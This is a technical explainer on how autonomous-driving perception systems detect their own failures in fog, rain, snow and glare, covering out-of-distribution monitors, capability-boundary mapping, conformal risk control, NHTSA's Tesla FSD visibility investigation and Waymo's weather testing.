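When pictures are slightly brightened, four out of five of the monitor's warnings are for pictures that the classifier got right. The monitor also misses all 63 of the classifier's errors on ordinary pictures, no matter how well it recognises brightness.

For driving, Schmidt and colleagues compared their Gaussian mixture with the accuracy of two segmentation networks in simulated fog. They measured accuracy by mean IoU, here calculated from the area of each class instead of from boxes. The visibilities below follow from the fog densities they used:

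| Visibility | AUROC for recognising the fog | Mean IoU, P2F | Mean IoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.68 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 300 m | 0.87 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 150 m | 0.985 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

This is encouraging, because the fog that the monitor missed was also the least harmful. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 in absolute value, but each is based on only three fog levels. These correlations don't show that the monitor would pick out the images with the most errors among those with the same fog.

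In another experiment, they added fog to photographs of roads with lost cargo and other small obstacles, and measured how well both networks detected them. At a visibility of 150 m, the average precision of U3HS fell from 55.8 to 50.1, while that of P2F rose from 66.6 to 69.6. The fog harmed only one of the networks at this task, but a monitor that uses only the image would give the same warning for both.

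Keser and colleagues checked whether unfamiliar images cause more errors by testing German-trained segmentation networks on Indian streets. They kept only the images that their Grounding DINO monitor rated as most familiar:

| Images kept | Mean IoU of one network |
|---|---|
| All | 43.6 |
| 75% | 44.7 |
| 50% | 46.9 |
| 25% | 49.4 |

Unfamiliarity was somewhat related to errors. But the network improved by less than 6 points after the monitor rejected three quarters of the images, and a car that refused to drive that often would be of little use. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise found that a monitor of unfamiliar activations was less helpful than one trained on labelled failures for catching people the detector missed in rain, snow and fog.

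Adding bad weather to the training data can widen the gap between the weather a monitor flags and the weather the detector cannot handle. Schmidt and colleagues note that a condition stops being unusual once it is in the training set. But on Tang and colleagues' matched drives, training on snow recovered only part of the accuracy lost in snow. A distance monitor fitted to the same snowy data would treat snow as normal and would not flag the remaining loss.

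Research on aircraft that land by camera has reached a similar conclusion. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls out-of-distribution detection a rough proxy for errors at best. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features that the network's output relies on are present inside the network. An image can look normal and produce a confident output even when these features are absent. This check would be harder for a road detector, because pedestrian features are also absent when the street is empty.

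### Mapping what a detector can handle

Engineers can also measure a detector's scope directly, by testing it in many kinds of weather before it goes on the road. Li and colleagues do this with the ALONSO method. They edit the 7,481 labelled images of KITTI to add fog, rain, low light, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. Visibility is about 100 m at fog level 0.5 and about 50 m at the highest level.

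For each weather setting, they run a detector on the edited images and calculate its F1 for vehicles over the whole set. A setting counts as acceptable if the F1 is at least 0.65. The line between acceptable and unacceptable settings is the detector's capability boundary. Li and colleagues chose 0.65 because all three of their detectors reached it in clear weather:

| Detector | F1 in clear weather | Acceptable settings out of 4,201 | F1 at fog 0.5 and the lowest light |
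|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 (72%) | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 (54%) | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 489 (12%) | 0.667 |

YOLO11s was the best of the three detectors in clear weather and was acceptable in more settings than either of the others, but it was the only one to fail in this combination of fog and darkness. In 63% of all settings, at least one detector was acceptable and at least one failed.

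Three weather factors with nine levels each give 729 combinations, and testing a detector on thousands of images for each one takes a lot of computation. ALONSO therefore uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the F1 at untested settings from the results at similar ones. It also gives each estimate a standard deviation s, which is larger far from any test. The probability that a setting is acceptable is then:

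p = Φ((estimated F1 − 0.65) / s)

The function Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a probability. After seven tests of YOLO11s in fog and low light, the estimate for fog 0.5 and low light 0.875 was 0.658, with a standard deviation of 0.078. This gives p = 0.54, which is close to even odds on whether the setting was acceptable.

ALONSO measures the remaining doubt as the sum of p × (1 − p) over all untested settings. This product is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. The method selects the test that should reduce the sum the most, counting the reduction in doubt about neighbouring settings. In the example, it selected the uncertain setting as the eighth test, and the measured F1 was 0.643, just below the limit.

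For combinations of three factors, ALONSO stopped after an average of 69.3 tests instead of 729. In 188 of 190 trials, it wrongly accepted at most 5% of the unacceptable settings and wrongly rejected at most 5% of the acceptable ones. In the other two trials, Faster R-CNN failed at only 6 or 13 settings and ALONSO overlooked one of them, so even well-chosen tests can miss rare failures.

### Using another detector's boundary

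Li and colleagues then checked whether one detector's boundary could serve for another. They asked whether each detector would be acceptable at settings that lay between the tested ones:

| Source of the boundary | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The detector's own tests | 0.95% |
| Another detector's tests | 34.5% |
| Pooled tests, adjusted to the detector's general level | 12.3% |
| The same, with three times as many tests in total | 5.2% |

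If the detectors differed only in general quality, the adjustment should have removed most of the errors. The remaining 12.3% suggests that the detectors also respond differently to particular kinds of weather. Engineers should therefore measure the boundary again after replacing a detector, and probably after retraining one.

A simple weather sensor can accurately report fog with a visibility of 100 m, but whether the car can continue also depends on its detector and the light. The same problem affects the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to operate. A manufacturer might define this domain with separate limits, such as a minimum visibility and a maximum rainfall, but these don't account for how weather factors combine.

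In one KITTI frame, YOLO11s met the requirement with fog alone at 0.25 and with low light alone at 0.25, but with both together it found only one of four vehicles and its F1 fell to 0.40. Separate limits of 0.25 for fog and low light would have allowed this combination. Stricter limits could exclude it, but they would also exclude many clear nights and light fogs that the detector can handle. A table of permitted combinations for each detector would be more accurate.

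*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* proposes learning such combinations from real driving data. Its monitor groups images by weather, type of road, time of day and image properties such as contrast, then calculates the share of images in each group with a detector error. A readable rule might class the detector as reliable on a clear day in a city when the contrast is about 0.67. The method also adds a margin to the error rate to account for small groups. If 5 of 100 images in a group contain an error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. For rare combinations such as snow at dusk, the margin may be too wide to justify driving.

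### From edited images to the road

The boundary also depends on the scene. Li and colleagues tried to predict it for a new frame from its clear image and from similar frames on the same drive, using features from DINOv2. They then improved the prediction with four tests on edited versions of the new frame:

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Average over the drive | 66.0% |
| Features of the new frame | 74.0% |
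| Features plus similar frames | 77.8% |
| The same, plus four tests | 82.0% |

Even after the four tests, the method accepted 16% of the settings in which the detector failed. A moving car also couldn't run these tests, because calculating F1 requires hand-drawn boxes around the vehicles. The relevant figure for a moving car is therefore 77.8%, the result without the tests.

That figure is for frames chosen at random from a drive, so a very similar frame from moments earlier or later was often available. Li and colleagues also held out a continuous stretch of road and simply copied the boundary of the most similar remaining frame. This got 38.7% of decisions wrong, compared with 24.1% for randomly chosen frames. Using the drive's average boundary was slightly better, with 37.8% wrong. The method may therefore transfer poorly to a new road, and Li and colleagues leave open whether it can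 be used on new routes in natural weather.

To use a boundary while driving, the car must also measure the current weather on the same scale as the edits. With low light at 0.875, YOLO11s had an F1 of 0.668 in fog at about 133 m visibility and 0.643 at 100 m. The boundary lies at roughly 107 m. If visibility is 100 m but the sensor reads 120 m, the car would wrongly classify its detector as good enough. Fog varies along a road, so a reading that is correct at the car may be wrong 80 m ahead.

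The small difference between 0.668 and 0.643 also shows that the detector doesn't suddenly break down at the boundary. An F1 of 0.65 is a low requirement, since a detector whose boxes are correct 90% of the time reaches it while missing 49% of the vehicles. ALONSO's tests don't count pedestrians. Before basing a weather limit on such a map, a manufacturer would have to choose a requirement based on missed road users and check the boundary on labelled drives in real fog, rain and snow.

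## Can the share of missed objects be bounded in advance?

A capability boundary describes the weather in which a detector with a fixed confidence threshold is good enough. Engineers can instead choose the threshold so that the detector misses no more than a given share of objects. Conformal risk control does this with a statistical guarantee. It needs labelled images but no retraining, and it works with almost any detector.

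### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an engineer wants the detector to miss at most 20% of objects on average, so the limit α is 0.2. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect n labelled images that the detector did not train on, called calibration images.
2. Run the detector on them and keep every candidate box, even those with very low scores.
3. For a given threshold, compute the loss of each image. This is the number of real objects without a matching box above the threshold, divided by the number of real objects.
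4. Average the losses over all n images.
5. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies this rule:

n/(n+1) × mean loss + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The term 1/(n+1) is a safety margin that counts the next image as if the detector will miss every object in it. With α = 0.2 and 100 calibration images, the mean loss must be at most (0.2 × 101 − 1) / 100 = 0.192. This limit is 0.12 with 10 images and 0.199 with 1,000.

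An invented example with 100 images:

| Threshold | Mean loss | Left side of the rule | Within the limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.317 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.248 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.203 | No |
| 0.15 | 0.188 | 0.196 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.178 | Yes |

The engineer chooses a threshold of 0.15, because a lower one is not needed and would add false detections. A threshold of 0.20 fails because its mean loss, though below 0.2, exceeds the limit once the safety margin is added.

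### What the guarantee covers

If a new image comes from the same source as the n calibration images, its expected loss is at most α. Each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss is the average loss over all of them. The rule keeps this average at or below α even if the detector misses every object in the new image.

The guarantee holds on average over many new images and many possible calibration sets. A detector that finds every object in 80% of images and none in the other 20% would meet a limit of 0.2 on the average share of missed objects. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that the guarantee doesn't hold for every image or calibration set, and that a guarantee for each image is impossible without further assumptions.

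The loss also doesn't account for danger, so a parked car 80 m away counts as much as a pedestrian directly ahead. Empty roads can lower the average loss too, because Andéol and colleagues give images without objects a loss of zero. If half of the images show empty roads, the detector can miss 40% of the objects in the other half and still meet the limit.

Whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as fog, is usually still there a moment later. A 20% limit on the share of missed objects therefore doesn't mean that the car has an 80% chance of finding a missed pedestrian in the next frame.

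### Why persistent weather breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new image would not change how likely the sequence is. Images drawn at random from one large collection satisfy this condition, but frames from a drive through fog don't, because the fog lasts for minutes or hours and affects nearly every frame.

Suppose 90% of a large calibration set shows clear weather, in which the detector misses 15% of objects, and 10% shows fog, in which it misses 60%. The mean loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.195, so the threshold satisfies a limit of 0.2. The guarantee holds on average over this mix of weather, but a car that spends an hour in fog still misses 60% of objects during that hour.

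Engineers can avoid this problem by calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of weather. The images then need to be exchangeable only with others from the same kind of weather, such as snow.

### A threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues tested this with YOLOv8x on DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. They used 889 images, between 187 and 256 for each condition, and repeatedly split them at random, using half for calibration and half for testing, so the snow threshold, for example, came from about 100 images.

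With a limit of 20%, the separate thresholds kept the share of missed objects between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits. On BDD100K's night images, separate thresholds also brought misses back within the limit, but they produced up to 117 false detections per image, compared with at most 6.2 on DAWN.

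A limit on the share of missed objects is hard to meet partly because some objects have no matching box at any threshold. Taylor and colleagues report that YOLOv8x missed 11% to 18% of objects even when they kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001. If 18 of 100 objects have no matching box, a 20% limit allows only two more misses, so the threshold must be low enough to keep boxes for 80 of the other 82. Some of those boxes score barely higher than boxes on empty road. No threshold could meet a 10% limit.

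The number of false detections also depends on which objects the annotators labelled. Taylor and colleagues cite a study that used conformal risk control to detect nodules in lung scans. The method produced 2.25 false detections per scan when the target was nodules marked by at least three readers, but 118 on a set where the readers agreed less. Labelling every faint pedestrian in fog would probably increase false detections in the same way. If annotators leave these pedestrians out, the threshold appears to produce fewer false detections and still meets its limit on missed objects, but the guarantee no longer covers those pedestrians.

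The car also has to identify the weather to select the right threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone but could not reliably separate fog from other conditions. Always using the lowest calibrated threshold would remove the need for a weather label, since lowering a threshold never increases misses. But the car would then have as many false detections on a clear day as in the worst condition.

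Weather labels are also broad. A threshold for "fog" bounds the average share of missed objects across the thin and dense fog in the calibration images, so the share can exceed that bound on a road where all the fog is dense. Splitting fog into several levels of visibility would help, but it would leave fewer calibration images for each level.

### Putting a price on a missed object

A fixed limit on misses leaves the number of false detections uncontrolled. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose a setting λ, the number of false detections an engineer would accept to avoid one missed object:

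cost = λ × missed objects + false detections

The simpler version uses the single threshold with the lowest total cost on the training data. The more elaborate version decides box by box. If a box has a probability p of marking a real object, keeping it adds an expected 1 − p false detections, while discarding it adds an expected cost of λ × p. Keeping the box is therefore cheaper or equally good when:

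p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

Here λ is how many times worse a missed object is than a false detection. With λ = 1, the car keeps boxes that are at least 50% likely to be real. That minimum falls to 9.1% with λ = 10 and to 1% with λ = 100. Choosing the rule with the highest F1 corresponds to a λ of about 1.8, which seems low if a miss could mean hitting a pedestrian.

A separate model estimates p from 68 features of each box, including its score, its size, its overlap with stronger boxes and some of the detector's internal outputs. Taylor and colleagues fitted it to 21,831 labelled BDD100K frames. Its probabilities were very well calibrated on other BDD100K frames. In DAWN's fog images they were too low, and about 17% of the boxes with p near the 9.1% minimum for keeping them were real. With λ = 10, the expected loss is 1.7 for discarding such a box and 0.83 for keeping it, so the rule discards some boxes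 in fog that it should keep.

Using a separate threshold for each weather condition hardly helped under this approach, with costs between 0.98 and 1.03 times those of a single threshold. Separate thresholds matter much more for keeping misses below the same limit in every condition than for minimising a fixed cost.

The cost setting has no guarantee yet. Taylor and colleagues plan to use conformal risk control to find the smallest λ that meets the miss limit in each weather condition, and to use that value whenever the engineer chooses a lower one. They also plan to correct the probabilities for each condition and run a fuller comparison with other thresholds. The guaranteed version would again require a weather label, and it could not recover objects that have no candidate box.

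### Counting boxes instead of objects

Taylor's weather thresholds build on the first step of SeqCRC, short for Sequential Conformal Risk Control, which Andéol and colleagues developed. SeqCRC sets three values: a confidence threshold, a margin that enlarges the boxes, and a cut-off for listing an object's possible classes. It works in two steps:

1. Choose the confidence threshold with conformal risk control.
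2. Choose the margin and the class cut-off for the boxes that remain.

The second step depends on the first, which would break the usual proof, so SeqCRC calculates two thresholds. The car uses the threshold with the safety margin, while the second step uses a slightly higher threshold without the margin. The higher threshold keeps fewer boxes, so the second step has to be more cautious.

In the main experiments, the loss for the first step compares only the number of boxes with the number of real objects:

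loss = max(0, real objects − boxes) / real objects

If an image contains ten pedestrians and the detector reports ten boxes, all of them on trees, this loss is zero. A low value therefore doesn't show that the detector found the pedestrians. Taylor and his co-authors replaced this loss with one that requires each object to have a matching box.

SeqCRC's second step does consider position. It pairs each real object with the nearest remaining box and checks how much of the object that box covers when enlarged by a margin. A missed pedestrian can therefore increase the margin for every box.

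Andéol and colleagues calibrated SeqCRC on 2,500 everyday photographs from COCO and tested it on another 2,500. With the detection transformer DETR and a limit of 2% for the first step, the measured loss was 1.8% and the detector kept an average of 18.9 boxes per image. They don't report how many of those boxes were false detections.

A reproduction by Taylor and colleagues shows that a system can meet its guarantee and still be of little use. SeqCRC's published code appears to misplace YOLOv8x's boxes when it processes several images at once. In one test, this reduced the detector's average precision from 45.1 to 10.7. SeqCRC compensated by making the boxes much larger. In one configuration, the ratio of enlarged to original box size was 4.54 in the published results and 1.24 in the reproduction, yet both met the overall limit of 10% almost exactly. The same configuration listed about 67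 possible classes for each object, which would give a car almost no information about what is ahead.

### Guarantees for detected objects only

Many conformal methods start from the boxes a detector outputs. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) calculates an interval for each edge of a box so that the intervals contain the true box with a chosen probability.

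The basic method measures how far a predicted edge was from the true one for n calibration objects, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage of a single edge, it takes the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 objects, this is the 90th error. If that error is 12 pixels, the interval extends 12 pixels on either side of the predicted edge. Covering all four edges at once requires another correction. Another version widens the interval when the detectors in an ensemble disagree.

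On COCO, the intervals contained the true box in 88% of cases, close to the 90% target, while an ensemble's uncorrected intervals did so in only 21%. But Timans and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to objects the detector finds.

*SCORE* (2026), a method for flying robots in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, limits its guarantee to obstacles that are in view, in range and unobstructed. It calls its inability to certify unperceived obstacles "a property of the theorem rather than a fixable gap". Conformal risk control can include missed objects because annotators have marked them in the calibration images. It then limits the average rate of such misses, but it can't establish that a particular stretch of road is empty.

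### Correcting for different weather

If engineers know how the weather on the road differs from the weather in the calibration set, they can weight each calibration image by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the calibration conditions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends risk control in this way.

In the earlier mixture, 10% of the calibration images showed fog. For a region where half of all driving is in fog, each foggy image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The weighted mean loss is then 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375, so the engineer would need a lower threshold to meet the 20% limit.

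Large weights make the result depend on a few images. For a car that drives only in fog, a set of 1,000 images with 100 foggy ones provides 100 useful examples. Weighting cannot help if the set contains no foggy images.

The calculation is easy here because weather is the only difference and its frequency is known. In practice, images also differ in traffic, light and location, and estimating the probability of a whole image is very hard. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which provides guarantees that remain valid as calibration data accumulate, assumes that the correct weights are given. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* notes that if the weights are estimated, a guarantee for a limited number of images would also have to account for errors in them. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of calculating such weights is an obstacle to using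 these methods in practice.

Another approach is to check during use whether the error rate has exceeded its limit. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this without assuming what the change will look like. Their test resembles a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the limit is being exceeded. After each frame, the money is multiplied by:

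1 + b × (loss − limit)

The bet b must be chosen before the loss is known. If the loss stays within the limit, the gambler cannot expect to gain money. An alarm raised when the gambler's money reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

With b = 1 and a limit of 0.2, a loss of 0.6 in every frame multiplies the money by 1.4 each time, so the alarm comes after nine frames. But calculating the loss requires knowing how many objects the detector missed, which a car doesn't know while driving. A manufacturer could run the test later on labelled recordings from its fleet. This might reveal a problem with a new winter but would not warn the car during the first snowstorm.

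### How many drives a guarantee needs

A threshold from clear weather can also lose its guarantee on false detections. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with ensembles of four lidar detectors. They discarded car detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which they chose so that the share of false detections among the rest, averaged over frames, stayed within a set maximum. Their method, Learn then Test, gives a stronger kind of guarantee than conformal risk control. With 95% probability over the choice of calibration data, the true average share is no higher than the maximum.

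On nuScenes, an uncertainty limit chosen in clear weather to allow at most 10% false detections resulted in about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The AUROC for separating correct from false detections was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so it did not reflect this increase. The limit was exceeded in rain because false detections were more common and were distributed differently across frames. The rainy and clear drives also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

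Whenever a transferred uncertainty limit was shown to keep false detections below the stricter limit of 1%, it also discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore recommend also setting a limit on missed objects and testing it in the same conditions.

These results treat every frame as independent, although nuScenes frames half a second apart show nearly the same scene. Counting whole drives is safer. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below α, the number of independent drives must be at least:

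n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Selecting a threshold requires at least 299 drives for a 1% limit (α = 0.01) and 29 for a 10% limit (α = 0.1), even if no drive contains an error. Testing the threshold afterwards requires additional drives. The nuScenes validation set contains 150 short drives, of which 24 show rain in daylight. After Patel and Jung divided the set for selection and testing, each part had 9 to 12 of these rainy drives, too few to confirm even the 10% limit.

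The same formula applies to a limit on missed objects. A limit of 20% requires at least 14 independent drives in each kind of weather, and more if the detector misses any objects. Thousands of frames from one snowstorm cannot replace these drives, because those frames show how the detector performs in that storm but give little evidence of how it will perform in the next one.

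## Do production cars notice lost visibility in time?

Millions of cars already have to detect when weather or light has made their camera images unreliable. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. The system should warn the driver when its cameras no longer work well enough. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether this warning fails or comes too late.

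### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026):

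| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |

NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect also became more specific. In 2024, NHTSA asked whether FSD reacts appropriately to poor visibility. Since 2026, it has asked whether FSD's "degradation detection system" recognises poor visibility and warns the driver appropriately. Tesla introduced this system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone.

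In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver early enough to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

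Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. That could mean anything from a slightly earlier alert to no crash at all, and it suggests the update would not have affected the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original and the updated system.

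These are allegations, and we can't tell from nine crashes how often the warning fails. If a timely warning lets the driver brake, there is no crash to report, so crash reports mostly cover cases where the warning was late, missing or ignored. To calculate a failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD drove into poor visibility and how often it warned in time. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told it that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

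FSD requires drivers to watch the road, and a driver who does can notice fog or glare without an alert. However, NHTSA suspects that some drivers didn't know that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes an investigation or pursues a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the US site Electrek. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision as of early December 2026.

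### What triggers Tesla's warning

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. In the letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla to describe the software that detects poor visibility, but doesn't explain how that software works.

It names two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the size of their training data, their classification thresholds and their numbers of correct and false warnings. The components are therefore probably trained classifiers that recognise conditions such as fog, glare and dust. They would then be more like a weather monitor than an ensemble or a variance head, which estimate the uncertainty of a detector's output.

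NHTSA also asks which "confidence value" triggers each alert. This could be a classifier's confidence that the image shows fog rather than the detector's confidence that it has found every car. The case is therefore evidence about one production warning system, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty estimates in the research sense work.

How a car presents its warning also matters. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A silent yellow message is presumably easier to overlook, especially for a driver looking out of the side window.

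Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers with frequent alerts, but the letter gives no reason. NHTSA also asks about updates that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they changed the number of real hazards that FSD missed. Raising a monitor's threshold to avoid false alarms can also suppress correct ones.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla argues that a camera-only system is cheaper, which would make large robotaxi fleets more affordable, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argues that contradictory data from several sensors create ambiguity that is riskier than relying on one type of sensor.

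Tesla has posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA quotes both statements in its letter and has asked Tesla whether they match the system's capabilities.

According to the NHTSA document that closed the first stage of the investigation, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this means that the network uses the camera's raw brightness values, it could preserve contrast that ordinary image processing loses. But it could not recover light that fog has scattered on its way from a distant car.

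Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo argues in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that these sensors complement each other, especially in bad weather. A cleaning system with heating elements keeps them clear, so the car doesn't have to pull over because of dirt or ice.

Musk's objection is partly valid. If the radar reports an object and the camera doesn't, the car has to choose which one to act on, and in the earlier example of a pedestrian in fog, only about 5% of such warnings were correct. But a car can use disagreement as a warning without determining which sensor is right. If the camera repeatedly misses vehicles that the radar tracks, that is a good reason to slow down.

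A camera-only car lacks this check and has to recognise fog from images that the fog has degraded. Recognising fog in those images is easier than finding a pedestrian in them. In tests by Keser and colleagues, the better image monitors recognised most real fog, but such monitors can't determine what the fog hides.

NHTSA's investigation doesn't settle this dispute, because it doesn't compare Tesla's crash rate with that of similar cars with radar. An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" could be informative. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. The title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

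快科技 also repeats earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. Musk reportedly admitted later, in a private message, that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. If these second-hand reports are accurate, the disagreement is partly about whether a good enough radar exists.

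### How Waymo tests and restricts its cars

Waymo said in October 2025 that its cars already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. But in July 2025, the company had not yet validated driverless operation in falling snow or on snow-covered ground, according to a statement quoted by The Denver Gazette (2025).

Waymo describes three ways of preparing for snow:

- It has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, in places such as Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.
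- It uses closed courses to test extreme situations, such as losing grip on ice.
- It simulates rare events, such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

Tens of thousands of miles in snow are useful experience, but too few to measure rare failures well. If Waymo's cars had driven 50,000 snowy miles without a serious failure, the failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, little more than a year's driving for many Americans. The actual evidence would be weaker, because many of the miles come from the same storms. Waymo therefore has to rely partly on simulation, and would need to show that its simulated snow makes the cars miss the same objects as real snow does.

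The company's cars also distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road surface, adjust their speed and share this information with the rest of the fleet. This helps a car estimate its stopping distance, but doesn't show whether its detector has missed a pedestrian. *Creating an all-weather Driver* gives no error rates or minimum visibility for driving.

In February 2026, Waymo was still validating its sixth-generation system in some of the snowiest US cities (Waymo, 2026). In Denver, a dozen of its cars mapped the city for at least five months with employees in the driver's seat, according to Westword. On 1 September, Waymo began offering driverless rides there to selected members of the public, with dozens of cars in a 60-square-mile area (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

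Waymo has opened driverless rides in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year, but did not say whether its cars would drive in snow, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced driverless passenger service in snow, so the Denver launch is not evidence that its cars carry passengers during snowfall.

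Waymo can also stop its service before or during bad weather. On 18 November 2026, it paused rides in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later, it paused service in the Bay Area because of a storm forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

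The San Francisco reports concern flooding and storms, not missed objects, but they show the difference between reacting to a failure and avoiding the conditions that cause it. A weather forecast can give hours of warning and doesn't depend on the car's perception, but it is too coarse to predict a patch of fog in one valley or the spray behind a lorry, so the car also needs its own monitor.

In the European Union, weather limits are part of the operational design domain that authorities approve. TNW explains that an automated car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping, when it reaches the boundary of this domain. To comply, the car has to recognise that boundary while it still has time to stop safely.

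### How early a warning has to come

A car can respond to a visibility warning by slowing down, handing control to a driver or stopping in a safe place. A handover isn't always possible. Tesla's Cybercab, which started commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Without a driver who can take over, the car has to slow down and stop by itself.

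If there is a driver, the warning must leave enough time to take over and brake. The takeover time runs from the alert until the driver begins to brake. In that time, the driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, understand the danger and move a foot to the pedal.

The necessary distance follows from the stopping-distance formula used earlier, with the takeover time in place of the reaction time. On a wet road with a friction of 0.25, these are the distances to a stationary obstacle at which the warning must come. The times in brackets are how long the car would take to reach the obstacle without braking:

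| Takeover time | 30 mph | 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 51 m (3.8 s) | 204 m (7.0 s) |
| 3 seconds | 78 m (5.8 s) | 262 m (9.0 s) |
| 6 seconds | 118 m (8.8 s) | 349 m (12.0 s) |

The takeover times are assumed rather than measured. One second is realistic only for a driver who is already watching the road and ready to brake, while a driver looking at a phone might well need more than six seconds. If the obstacle is a moving car, less distance may be enough.

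Suppose fog limits visibility to 50 m and the driver needs three seconds to take over. At 30 mph, the warning must come 78 m before a stopped car, but the cameras can't detect the car from more than 50 m away. The warning therefore has to respond to the fog, because one that depends on signs of the stopped car would come at least 28 m too late.

Short warning time is a problem for several of the methods tested in research. In the simulated drives by Vassilev and colleagues, the detectors often began to disagree about a hidden stop sign only when the car was about 25 m away. The version of TRIM that predicts missed objects 1.5 seconds ahead would cover only half of a three-second takeover, not counting the time needed to brake. A weather monitor can give an earlier warning because fog is usually present before the hidden obstacle comes into range.

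The car can also shorten its stopping distance by slowing down. With visibility of 50 m on the same wet road, it can stop in time from about 30 mph if braking starts after one second. That speed falls to 22 mph with a takeover time of three seconds and to 15 mph with six. These speeds assume that the detector finds the obstacle at the full 50 m, which it may not do.

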